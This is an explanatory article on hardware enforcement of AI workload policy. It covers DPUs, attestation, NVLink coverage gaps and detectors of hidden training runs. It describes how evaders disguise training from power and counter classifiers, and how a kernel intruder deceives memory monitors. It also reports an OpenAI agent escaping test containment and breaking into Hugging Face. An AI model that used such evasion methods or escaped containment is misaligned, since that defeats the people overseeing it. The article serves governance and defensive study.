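# Hardware-Enforced Limits on AI Workloads

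## What hardware-enforced workload policy is

Hardware-enforced workload policy means putting the rules about what a computing job may do into components that the job cannot change. A job, or workload, is one or more programs running on a cluster of computers, such as a training run, an inference service that answers users' requests, or an AI agent. The component that allows, blocks or slows an operation is the enforcement point. It may be a processor on a network card, a management controller on the server board, or logic inside an AI chip. Cloud companies already use such components to isolate customers from each other and from the company's own systems. Researchers in AI governance have proposed related components for the harder task of letting a government, or a group of governments, limit what the owner of an AI cluster does with it.

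### One rule in two places

The host, meaning the server's main processor with its operating system and drivers, ordinarily enforces rules such as "this job may not contact the internet". A program that wants a connection has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the request against a list and refuses it. *ClawLess* (2026), a security design for AI agents, works at this level. It monitors agents through small programs inside the kernel, which slow the system only slightly and which an administrator can update without rebuilding the kernel. *ClawLess* assumes that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism, and that someone will eventually lure them into malicious behaviour because they constantly take in unvetted material online.

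If such an agent finds a flaw that gives it control of the kernel, it can write to the memory that holds the list and the code that consults it, so it can delete the rule. Anderson (1972) warned the US Air Force of this weakness in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, saying that a single hostile user could modify an operating system to bypass or suspend its controls. AI systems can now act as that hostile user. The German broadcaster DW reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test with limited internet access escaped its containment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models.

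Now move the rule to a data processing unit (DPU), which *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) describes as a network card with its own general-purpose processors and its own Linux system. Traffic through the card has to pass a check against a list in the card's own memory. An intruder who controls the host can still hand the card anything at all. Rasifard, Farahani Khojasteh and colleagues (2026), in *SADRA*, a design for checking access rights on network cards, assume exactly this: the intruder owns every program on the host, kernel included, and submits forged, expired and borrowed permissions. What the intruder cannot do is rewrite the list or skip the check, so the rule still holds after the host has fallen. (The card needs the right settings for this. By default, according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the host can switch a BlueField DPU back into a plain network card.)

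However, a card that relies on the host to identify the sender can't distinguish one job from another once an intruder controls the host. A rule that bars one job from contacting the internet then has to bar everything on the server, unless the card can identify the requesting process by itself, as SADRA's hardware does.

Fast networking is another reason to move the check out of the host's kernel. Large clusters use remote direct memory access, in which network cards read and write other machines' memory without involving the main processor. The individual transfers bypass the kernel even when it is uncompromised, so rules about them have to be enforced elsewhere.

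### The parts of the machine

A current AI server comes as a rack. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 36 main processors and 72 GPUs, the accelerators that do most of the AI computation. Gigabyte's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists the contents of one tray: two main processors, four GPUs with up to 288 GB of memory each, eight network ports of 800 Gb/s, two DPU ports of 400 Gb/s, and a 1 Gb/s management port. The management port is the usual route to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer used to power, monitor and update the server remotely.

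The scale-up network, here NVLink, connects the GPUs within the rack at a combined 216 TB/s. The scale-out network, InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects racks through their network cards at 32.4 TB/s per rack. Only a ninth of a tray's network capacity runs through its DPU ports, and NVLink traffic bypasses the DPU entirely. A rule enforced only on the DPU therefore covers a small part of the traffic between chips, although that part may well include the route to the internet.

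Nearly every one of these components runs firmware, low-level code that its maker usually has to sign. Secure boot enforces the signatures by having each stage of start-up check the next before running it, beginning with code fixed in the chip at manufacture. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a full version for Nitro, Amazon's set of separate cards and chips for running its cloud servers. Nitro's main card first verifies its own firmware. If it detects a change, the keys for the next stage stay locked and the server is taken out of service. Otherwise, the card verifies the firmware of the rest of the server, while a security chip on the main board holds the main processors and the BMC in reset until those checks pass.

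Attestation makes the same checks readable to outsiders through a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code and configuration it is running. *RFC 9334* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, the internet engineering community's reference document on attestation, divides the work among an attester, which produces the evidence, a verifier, which appraises it, and a relying party, which decides what to do about the result. Outsiders often want such a statement about a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose code and data the host cannot read or alter, barring attacks on the hardware.

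Attestation reports on a device but does not block anything by itself. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted AI model only to devices that attest correctly. A device that fails does not get that model, but it can still run any other software its owner chooses. A correct attestation from one server also gives no information about any other server. Blocking requires a component that acts on a missing or bad result, such as the watchdog timer they describe, which runs in protected hardware and forces a reboot unless it keeps receiving fresh proof of the system's health. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the same distinction in its proposals for AI chips. A TEE supports verification of what a chip has done, while enforcement comes from an operating licence, a signed permission that expires and that the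 chip needs in order to run normally.

### Three kinds of limit

Some rules cap the amount of computation, some cap the resources a job may use, and some forbid particular actions. These three kinds of rules need different equipment, though people often discuss them together.

The amount of computation in a training run, C, is roughly

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r the peak speed of each in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, u the fraction of that peak the job achieves, and t the running time. A since-revoked US executive order of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the peak 8-bit training speed that NVIDIA gives for one NVL72 rack, 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP per second, reaching that figure would take about two and a half years. A 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of the same GPUs would need about 40 hours. (Real runs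 fall short of peak, so both times would be longer.) A cap on C therefore needs something that counts across thousands of chips and keeps the count over time, since no single chip's share of the work reveals the total.

Resource limits restrict N and r by capping how many chips a job may connect, how much memory or bandwidth it gets, and how fast each chip runs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss limiting the number of accelerators in a training cluster, which would constrain large runs without affecting small ones. Such a limit is easier to check than a running total of computation. But it bounds only the rate of computation, not t, so a developer can still reach a large C by training for longer.

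Limits on actions concern connections, files and programs. They include the internet rule and a rule that model weights may leave a device only in encrypted form. The amount of computation a workload uses has little bearing on these limits, because an agent can do harm with one connection while using almost no computation, and a huge training run can proceed without contacting the internet.

Most governance proposals start from the first two kinds because compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument. Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power; the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. It is excludable because a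 chip that one party is using is unavailable to everyone else, unlike a published algorithm, which can be copied indefinitely. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. The concentrated supply chain also makes compute easier to control. ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips depend on, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design.

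The argument is much stronger for training than for use. As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, individual copies of a trained model can run on relatively little hardware, which will not trigger a compute limit. Better algorithms also lower the amount of compute a given capability requires, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

### Who is bound

Whether a limit works depends on whom or what it is meant to constrain: the job, the tenant (the customer who runs jobs on someone else's hardware), or the operator (the company or state that owns and runs that hardware). The policy authority is whoever can write or change the rules that the enforcement point applies. One organisation can fill several of these roles. For example, an AI company that trains on its own cluster is its own tenant and operator, and usually its own policy authority.

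Amazon's cloud uses separate hardware to enforce rules that a tenant cannot change, even when the tenant controls all the software on the server's main processors. A customer can rent a whole "bare-metal" server, which runs no Amazon software on those processors. According to AWS, the separate Nitro cards still mediate all access to the outside network, and the security chip still prevents the main processors from updating the server's firmware.

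None of that binds Amazon, which writes the cards' firmware and can replace it on running machines with software it has signed itself. NVIDIA's DPUs have a stricter setting called Zero Trust, though the name can mislead. According to NVIDIA, the mode locks out the host's administrator but leaves the card under the full control of the data-centre administrator, who can undo the restriction with a command from the card's own operating system.

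Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that no person or system has any way to log in to its cloud servers or read the memory of customers' machines, and slides from AWS (2026) attribute this to layers of hardware, software and contract terms. These layers give customers real protection against a rogue employee, but they are much less useful to a regulator who wants to restrain the company, because Amazon can change every one of them.

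Who holds the hardware matters as much as who writes the rules. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever physically possesses a chip decides which networks it connects to. An operator who dislikes the rule on a DPU can replace the card with an ordinary one. The makers of these devices mostly do not try to prevent this. Rasifard and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope and trust any firmware or management software that can alter the card's security state, and CNAS notes that commercial security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. This is reasonable in a cloud, where the operator has no reason to attack its own equipment.

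For a device to bind its operator, someone else must control the rules, and the hardware must resist tampering by its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a device. An auditable "guarantee processor" would sit between each AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that wipes its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The processor could simply verify claims about the chip's use, or it could also enforce rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set those rules. The device's usefulness for governance depends mostly on who holds that power, because if the owner can change the rules, the device restrains the owner hardly more than a DPU does.

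### The reference-monitor test

Anderson's study for the Air Force also supplied the test that security engineers still apply to an enforcement point. It describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked, with no group of programs exempt.
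- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied this to a Honeywell computer of the time running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while doing work on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

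For the internet rule, Rasifard and colleagues argue that a check on the network card meets two of the three requirements, since every remote request passes through it and host software cannot alter it. Whether it meets the third, smallness, depends on what the card runs. SADRA puts its checks in fixed hardware logic, and its designers proved the main security properties for a formal model of the system. Enforcement reduced its speed only slightly, from 90 to 91 Gb/s down to 89.5 Gb/s. In contrast, a DPU that runs a complete Linux system has far more code than Anderson considered too large.

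Anderson's concept also assumes adequate physical security around the machine. A cloud operator can meet that condition against its tenants, who never enter the building. A government that wants to restrain the operator cannot take it for granted, because the operator runs the building. In that case, "tamper-proof" has to mean resistant to people with tools and time as well as to hostile software.

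## What each part of the machine can see and stop

Anderson's reference monitor has to check every relevant operation, and whether a component can do that depends on where it sits in the machine. A training step spread over several racks takes a very different route through the hardware than an AI agent's tool call, in which the model asks a program to act on its behalf.

### One training step

When a large language model trains on several NVL72 racks, each batch of text arrives from storage over the ordinary data-centre network, through the DPU in each tray. The host passes the batch to the GPUs and queues the small programs they will run. Each GPU then runs a forward pass to compute the model's predictions and a backward pass to compute gradients, which indicate how much each of the model's weights should change. Weights and gradients are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked next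 to the GPU. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so the GPUs that share it exchange partial results over NVLink throughout both passes.

Different racks have now processed different text, and they have to average their gradients before updating any weights. They send the gradients over the scale-out network through network cards that NVIDIA calls SuperNICs. The optimizer, the part of the training program that applies the gradients, then changes the weights, and the next step begins. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with computation filling 55–80% of it and power draw falling by about 30% while the chips synchronise.

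Very little of a training computation passes through the DPU, which handles only the incoming training text and, occasionally, an outgoing saved copy of the model. The BMC can measure swings in power but has no access to the data. Only the accelerators and their memory hold the whole computation.

### One tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a company's accounts. The request comes in through the DPU, and the GPUs generate a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading the weights and a stored record of the earlier tokens from HBM each time. Some of those tokens spell out a tool call, such as an instruction to fetch a web page. The GPUs generate them with the same arithmetic as any other text. The tool call becomes an action only when an ordinary program on the host reads the text and opens a connection. That connection goes out through the DPU, which can check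 the destination and block the connection. If the host encrypts the connection, the DPU can still read the addresses and count the bytes, but it can't read the contents.

Some tool calls never reach the DPU. A tool that deletes a file on the server's own drive may send nothing over the network. The agent program also often runs on a different machine from the model, sometimes at a different company. Then the DPU beside the GPUs carries only text, and the machine running the agent program has to enforce any rule about the action.

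The DPU is therefore a reasonable place to limit what an agent does but a poor place to limit training. The reverse is roughly true of the processors on the accelerator.

### The enforcement points compared

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) assesses most of these components as possible locations for a guarantee processor. The table draws on that assessment and adds the scale-up switch.

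| Enforcement point | What it sees | What it can stop | What bypasses it | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software in a TEE | Code and data loaded for each job | Jobs that users submit through it | Any other software the operator starts instead | The operator, though attestation reveals the change |
| BMC or its plug-in module | Power use and other board readings | The whole server, by cutting power or holding it in reset | Everything on the main data path | The operator, most easily if it is a plug-in module |
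| DPU or network card | Traffic through its ports; GPU memory, if it has read access | Connections, packets, bandwidth | NVLink traffic and work inside the server | The operator, by swapping the card |
| Processors on the accelerator | The chip's memory, counters and instructions | Single programs or the whole chip | Work on other chips; attacks on the firmware check | The chip maker, which signs the firmware |
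| High-bandwidth memory | Weights, gradients, stored tokens | Nothing today | Arithmetic inside the GPU between reads | The memory and chip makers |
| Scale-up switch | Traffic among the rack's GPUs | Traffic between GPUs in different partitions | Traffic within a partition or through network cards | The operator sets the partitions; NVIDIA makes the switch |

Host software in a TEE is the quickest option to deploy. The processor uses its built-in keys to sign a record of the software and data that a developer loaded, and an auditor can check that record later. Like any attestation, the record does not stop the developer from running other workloads unrecorded.

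The processors on the accelerator can monitor more than any other part of the machine. NVIDIA reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU, and one group of them, the GPU System Processor, has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. A regulator would need NVIDIA's help to use these cores, because the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

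The HBM entry in the table mostly describes what future memory could do. Current memory has little or no programmable logic, but Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add processors in or near it. Petrie and Aarne like this option because every leading accelerator needs HBM and few companies can make it. A processor there could take snapshots of a job's state and recompute a random sample of the work to check that the GPU did what its owner claimed.

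A component that outsiders can easily add is generally one the owner can easily remove. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card partly because an operator can swap it for another maker's product, as Amazon does in its own NVL72 systems. A governance version is therefore possible without redesigning the GPU. To keep the operator from removing the card, they add an enclosure and route the accelerator's data through the card. The plug-in version of the BMC is just as easy to remove and sits off the main data path, so an attacker can feed it false readings more easily.

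For a government dealing with an operator, the table's last column matters about as much as the others combined, but it hardly matters for a cloud company dealing with its tenants.

### The link the DPU does not control

The Vera Rubin NVL72 comes with a control system called BlueField Astra. According to NVIDIA's announcement, "the DPU controls all network I/O to and from the compute node". Cloud companies already used DPUs to manage north-south traffic, which connects users and applications to the cluster. With Astra, the DPU also programs the SuperNICs, which carry east-west traffic between GPUs across the cluster. It does this over a dedicated connection, and the host's operating system can no longer change the SuperNICs' settings. A tenant who rents the bare machine can send gradients through a SuperNIC but can't change which other machines that SuperNIC may reach.

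This is an improvement for cloud companies, and the statement is accurate for network cards. Even there, "controls" means that the DPU writes the rules and the SuperNIC enforces them. The gradients do not pass through the DPU's processors, so software on the DPU cannot inspect them in transit.

The statement does not cover NVLink, which the announcement never mentions. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a reseller's description, shows a compute tray whose NVLink connectors are separate from its DPU and SuperNICs. The GPUs send data to each other through those connectors and switches in the same rack, bypassing the DPU and SuperNICs. NVIDIA lists this rack as in full production, so the bypass exists in current hardware.

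NVIDIA's operator manual *Network Isolation* treats Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink as three independent networks, each with its own mechanism for keeping tenants apart. The operator has to configure and verify each one separately. According to NVIDIA's *FAQs* for the same software, DPUs enforce the separation on Ethernet, a central manager on InfiniBand, and a controller called NMX-C on NVLink.

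NMX-C runs on one of the rack's own switches and sorts the GPUs into partitions. According to NVIDIA's switch manual, GPUs in different partitions can't communicate over NVLink. GPUs in the same partition can share memory, and the program that arranges this sharing between trays runs in each tray's host operating system, the part of the server that a tenant or intruder is most likely to control. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* lists support only for GB200 machines, an older generation of 72-GPU rack. Vera Rubin's similar design suggests that its partitions work the same way, but the bypass doesn't depend on this.

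A job that fits in one rack can therefore run without sending any of the traffic between its chips through a DPU. At 40% of NVIDIA's quoted peak 8-bit speed, one rack performs about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in 30 days and would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. This gap in coverage matters little for the largest training runs, which need more than one rack and so have to send traffic through network cards. It matters more for fine-tuning and smaller models, and most for inference, because a rack can serve a very large model while sending only prompts and answers through its DPUs.

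An operator can partly close the gap by setting small NVLink partitions, which cap how many GPUs a tenant can connect at full speed. These partitions don't limit the operator, because it holds the credentials to change them.

### Inferring what a job is

Even a well-placed component often can't read a job's code, because the tenant has encrypted it or the developer regards it as a trade secret. Many proposals therefore rely on guessing the type of job from its physical effects. (An alternative is for the developer to declare the computation and let a device check samples of it, which belongs with the limits on joining chips together.)

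Power is the most studied signal. In a synchronous training run, power draw rises and falls once a second as the GPUs alternate between computing and communicating. Inference, which answers users' requests, has a less regular pattern because requests arrive at random and the software keeps regrouping them into new batches. At a finer scale, the optimizer update is also visible in the power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that memory speed limits the update more than arithmetic does, so the GPU's power draw briefly drops in a way that inference doesn't reproduce.

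Network traffic also helps distinguish training from inference. Servers training a model together exchange large amounts of gradient data at regular intervals, while an inference service sends small amounts of text at irregular times. Performance counters inside the GPU also measure how busy the processor is, how much memory the job uses and how fast data moves in and out.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points to another clue in the instruction mix, the share of instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations. This share is high in AI because neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so it should help to tell AI from, say, video rendering. It is less useful for telling training from inference, since both mostly involve the same kind of arithmetic.

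### Where the 95% figure comes from

Governance papers often cite an accuracy of 95% for this kind of guess, but the experiment behind that figure tested something much narrower. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud companies help enforce AI rules, cites classifiers that reached 95% at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Ansari (April 2026) describes this as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training.

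The data come from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Tang and colleagues ran and labelled 3,430 jobs, all of which they describe as AI training, on a university cluster with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs in each server. The jobs covered 26 variants from ten families of neural network, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT.

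In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), Weiss, McDonald and colleagues took seven sensor readings per GPU, including power, temperature and memory use, which gave them 19,481 recordings. They cut each recording into 100 or 1,000 windows, computed the average or the spread of the readings in each window, and trained standard classifiers on 80% of the recordings. On the remaining 20%, the best classifiers identified the network correctly more than 95% of the time.

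So the experiment showed that sensors can reveal which network a job is training if the network is one of a known set. It included no inference or non-AI work, and nobody was trying to hide anything. The figure may also be somewhat inflated. Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the data by GPU rather than by job. If so, recordings from two GPUs working on the same job could fall on opposite sides of the split.

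### Tests against deliberate disguise

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against evasion. Three studies have since done so, with sensors at three distances from the chip.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a detector to recognize ML training from nine counters that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, read once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and alternated for five rounds between inventing disguises and retraining the detector. Overall, the detector distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. In the hardest test, the evader had a copy of the detector's internals. One method ran that copy alongside the job and trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%. Such methods evaded the existing detector up to 94% of the time. The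 detector caught 43–87% of these attacks after retraining on other disguises, and all of them after retraining on the attacks themselves.

Training on several GPUs was easier to catch, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because serious training needs many GPUs, but Rahman and Tajdari tried only four multi-GPU disguises, on machines with at most eight GPUs. The detector also raised a false alarm on about 3% of the short windows that contained no training. At that rate, a provider running inference on 100,000 GPUs would have about 3,000 flagged at any moment, unless it raised the threshold or waited for repeated alarms.

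These counters work for a cloud company monitoring its tenants if the company controls the host software that reads them. On a bare-metal server, the tenant controls that software and can falsify the readings. An operator can also send false readings to a regulator. For this reason, Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if hardware protects and signs the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the counters by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four disguises:

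- splitting the optimizer update into chunks,
- slowing the job down,
- mixing training steps with decoy inference,
- and mixing decoy inference with LoRA, a method that updates only a small add-on to the model.

The classifier caught the first three disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it hadn't been trained on that disguise. It caught the diluted LoRA only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the brief power dip of the optimizer update raised this to 98% or more, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so a new one might evade it more often. The four disguises reduced the evader's training speed by 28% to 69%. A probe of this kind doesn't rely on the operator's software, but somebody has to install it on the operator's premises and guard it.

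Kimpson and colleagues moved the sensor to the power supply of the whole facility, where a regulator could most plausibly put one. They used simulated power data and a sonar method that tracks a drifting rhythm. When nothing was done to hide the training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them from five-minute recordings. Most disguises failed. The best one randomly varied the amount of work in each step, and 13% of runs that used it were still undetected after a day. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

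However, the method detects a rhythm that some legitimate inference, such as large offline batches, may also produce. An operator could also install energy storage that smooths the load before it reaches the meter, and might do so anyway to please the grid company. Even a correct detection reveals little about the size of the run, so this kind of meter can't enforce a cap on C, the total number of operations.

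The three studies suggest that hiding conventional training is possible but expensive. The evidence is good for single GPUs and small servers, but the evidence for a whole data centre still relies on simulation.

### Why training and inference are converging

All of this assumes that training looks different from inference, which is becoming less true. Developers now train reasoning models and agents largely by reinforcement learning. In the first step, called rollout, the model runs inference to write many attempts at a task. A grader then scores the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more likely.

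Rollout takes up most of the time in many runs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) reports that it took 49% of the time per step on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports 70–80% of total training time for typical tasks. Developers generate the attempts with the same software that serves customers, and *SortedRL* (2026) notes that the speed of HBM is the main constraint on both. Power and counter readings during rollout should therefore look much like those during customer serving.

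The two stages can run on separate machines. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems in which one set of machines generates attempts and another updates the model. The machines in the first set never perform a backward pass, so a detector for backward passes would not flag them. The attempts leave as text, which is far smaller than gradients and looks like the output of any other inference service. An operator could therefore follow an inference-only rule at one site and still do most of the work of a training run there.

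Some signs may remain. Gholipour and Assuncao caution that rollout "is not ordinary serving". The generating machines process large batches of prompts at once and need fresh weights whenever the model changes, so a regular inflow of very large files would be suspicious. It is unknown whether a detector could rely on this. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement-learning runs among their workloads, and the only training Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was ordinary fine-tuning.

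Convergence also makes compute harder to count. A rule that counts only the machines that update weights misses most of the chip time in such a run. If the rule counts operations on all machines, it still gives rollout less weight than its share of chip time, because chips waiting for memory perform fewer operations per second. Counting all inference instead would cover every chatbot.

Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that developers can get more capability out of a finished model during inference, through longer reasoning, repeated sampling and better agent software, and that the compute thresholds in the EU Act and the revoked US order do not address inference. Even a perfect training detector would not stop developers from adding capability this way.

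### Why hardware signals do not reveal harm

Suppose two people send the same model prompts of equal length, one asking how a vaccine works and the other how to make a virus spread more easily. If the answers are also equally long, the GPU performs nearly the same sequence of matrix multiplications for both, on different numbers. Power draw, counter readings, instruction mix and traffic volume will be almost identical. These signals don't reveal what an answer says, so they can't be used to judge it. Rahman and Tajdari present this as an advantage because it lets a regulator monitor a data centre without learning its customers' secrets.

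Finer measurements can reveal some content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that reconstructs users' text from the routing inside mixture-of-experts models, which activate different parts of the network for different tokens. Deciding whether the text is harmful is harder than recovering it, because the answer often depends on facts outside the machine. For example, a working exploit can help an engineer fix a software flaw or help a criminal attack it.

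A processor with access to the GPU's memory could run a separate AI model that reads and judges the text. Running that model on protected hardware would make it harder to switch off, but the judgements would still be only as good as the model. The model would also need access to the conversations that TEEs exist to protect.

Tool calls pose a milder version of the same problem. A DPU can detect that an agent is uploading 40 megabytes to a code-hosting site, and it can block the site or cap the volume. But it can't distinguish a bug fix from a stolen customer database, so rules enforced there have to be based on destination and volume.

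## Network and file rules enforced by data processing units

Amazon has enforced network and storage rules on separate cards for more than a decade. It moved network processing onto a card in 2013 and access to network storage a year later, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020). AWS (2024) describes the resulting system, Nitro, as the platform for all its modern cloud servers. NVIDIA sells cards with similar controls to other operators, and its current model is BlueField-4.

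### How a rule reaches a packet

The operator first sends the rule to the card by a route that the host can't use. In Nitro, the main card is the only gateway between a server and Amazon's management systems. AWS says that the card authenticates and logs every command, and that each management system can issue only the commands it needs. AWS also proved that the code reading those commands has no memory-safety errors, which can let a malformed message overwrite a program's memory. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that in normal operation Nitro components only answer commands and never open a connection themselves, so an outgoing connection would suggest a break-in.

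BlueField cards have a separate management port. In NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), all management traffic uses its own network, and the card looks like an ordinary network card to the host. The guide tells operators to set the same root password on the management controller of every card in the system. Anyone who obtains that password can probably change the rules on all of them.

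Next, the card's processors translate the rule into entries in a match-and-act table. Each entry pairs a pattern with an action. The pattern covers fields in the packet's header, such as the source, the destination and the port number, which indicates the service a packet is for. The action is to pass the packet, drop it or limit matching traffic to a set rate. Operators and security companies can use NVIDIA's DOCA Flow library to build these tables and chain them together, and the card's networking hardware then applies them.

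Nitro's network card also handles customers' firewall rules, rate limiters, routing and encapsulation, according to *Nitro*, a set of conference notes (martoc, 2019). Encapsulation wraps each packet in an outer packet addressed to the physical server that hosts the destination. This also restricts access, because the card has no entry for another customer's private addresses and so has nowhere to send a packet addressed to one.

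Checking every packet against the full set of rules would be slow, so switches of this kind usually do the full check only on the first packet of a new flow. Software on the card's processors makes the decision and writes it into the hardware table, and the hardware then handles the rest of the flow. NVIDIA says its version of Open vSwitch, a widely used software switch, can hold up to 256,000 such entries. The card can also track connections. If a job opens a connection to an allowed server, the replies get through, but outsiders can't start a connection to the job.

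In the last step, the card carries out the action. To limit the data rate, it typically keeps an allowance of bytes, adds to it at the permitted rate and subtracts the size of each packet. When the allowance runs out, the card delays or drops packets until the allowance builds up again.

With Astra, an operator also sets rules for the SuperNICs through the DPU's management port. These rules could let a server exchange gradients only with other servers of the same tenant. According to NVIDIA, the tenant can't even view these settings.

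NVIDIA says that BlueField-4 enforces network and file rules at up to 800 Gb/s, which would be enough for both DPU ports of a Vera Rubin tray at full speed. There seems to be no independent test of that figure yet. *Packet Filtering with VPP on BlueField-3 Arm Cores and 100G NICs* (Haryachyy, 2026) reports the closest test, which ran a packet filter on the sixteen general-purpose cores of the previous card. That test measures the software path, whereas NVIDIA's figure presumably refers to the hardware tables. The software path still matters for security, because a hostile job could try to overload it by opening new flows as fast as possible.

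### Rules about files

A packet rule can block access to a storage server but can't protect a single file on it. DOCA Vault, which NVIDIA launched on 31 May 2026 according to Lockwood, adds rules about files. It works because the DPU sits between the host and the storage. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA SNAP Virtio-fs Service Guide*, the DPU connects to a network file system and presents it to the host as a local device. The host uses a standard driver and has no direct access to the network file system.

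Each attempt to open, read or write a file reaches the DPU as a request. Vault identifies the process that made the request, checks the process, file and action against its policy, and allows or refuses the request. For example, an operator could let only the inference program read the model weights and let nothing overwrite them. Vault would then block an intruder who tried to copy the weights from a command shell on the same server. NVIDIA says Vault can also restrict which programs run and prevent the creation of new files.

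Nitro's storage cards present disks instead of file systems, so they can encrypt data and limit its transfer rate, but they can't apply a rule to a single file.

Vault covers only the files that the DPU serves, not those on a drive attached directly to the server. It also loses control of a file's contents once an allowed process has read them into the host's memory. An intruder who controls the kernel can then copy them, and only the packet rules can stop that copy from leaving the server.

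Vault is very new. NVIDIA's notes for version 3.5 of its DOCA software, *Changes and New Features*, cover neither Vault nor BlueField-4. Most of the public evidence about Vault still comes from NVIDIA's own announcement.

### Reading the host's memory

Vault gets its information about processes from DOCA Argus, a monitoring program that runs on the DPU. Argus reads the host's memory over the DPU's connection to the host, without using the main processor. It first identifies the version of the Linux kernel and loads a map of where that version keeps its records. It then follows those records to list the running processes, their open files and their network connections. It also computes a fingerprint of each program, which it can compare with a list of approved software.

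According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus reads only kernel records and pauses between scans for a time the operator sets. It raises an alert if it finds, for example, a hidden process, a program that wasn't in the original software image, or a command shell connected to a remote machine. NVIDIA says Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods that, like Argus, need no program on the host, but its announcement doesn't name the products compared or the test used.

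Argus reports problems, and another system has to act on them. NVIDIA has been working to speed up that response for AI agents. In September 2026 it published a reference design for agent safety that combines software and hardware controls (NVIDIA, 2026), and in October it introduced Sentry, which it says contains threats within milliseconds (NVIDIA, 2026). At 800 Gb/s, however, a server can send 100 megabytes in one millisecond. A packet rule avoids this problem because the card applies it before the data leaves.

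### When the host is compromised

NVIDIA says that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies that a BlueField card enforces. This claim is well founded for packet rules if the operator has locked the host out of the card's settings and the card's own software has no exploitable flaw. The card applies these rules without help from the host. It reads the destination from the packet, and a packet with a false destination won't reach the intruder's target. An intruder can forge the source address, but the card also detects which host-side port the packet came through and can drop packets whose source address doesn't belong to that port.

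Rules about processes are much weaker because they depend on records that the host's kernel writes. Researchers have studied this problem for over twenty years, mostly with monitors that inspect a virtual machine from outside, and they call it the semantic gap. The monitor reads raw bytes and has to use the kernel's own data structures to interpret them. An intruder who controls the kernel also controls those structures and can deceive the monitor in several ways:

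- take a process off the list that the monitor reads while continuing to run it,
- act between two scans and then restore everything,
- switch the kernel to an altered copy of a record and leave the original for the monitor,
- or run hostile code inside an approved process.

Argus partly addresses some of these. Its alert for hidden processes suggests that it compares several kernel records. It also reports memory that becomes executable, a common sign of injected code.

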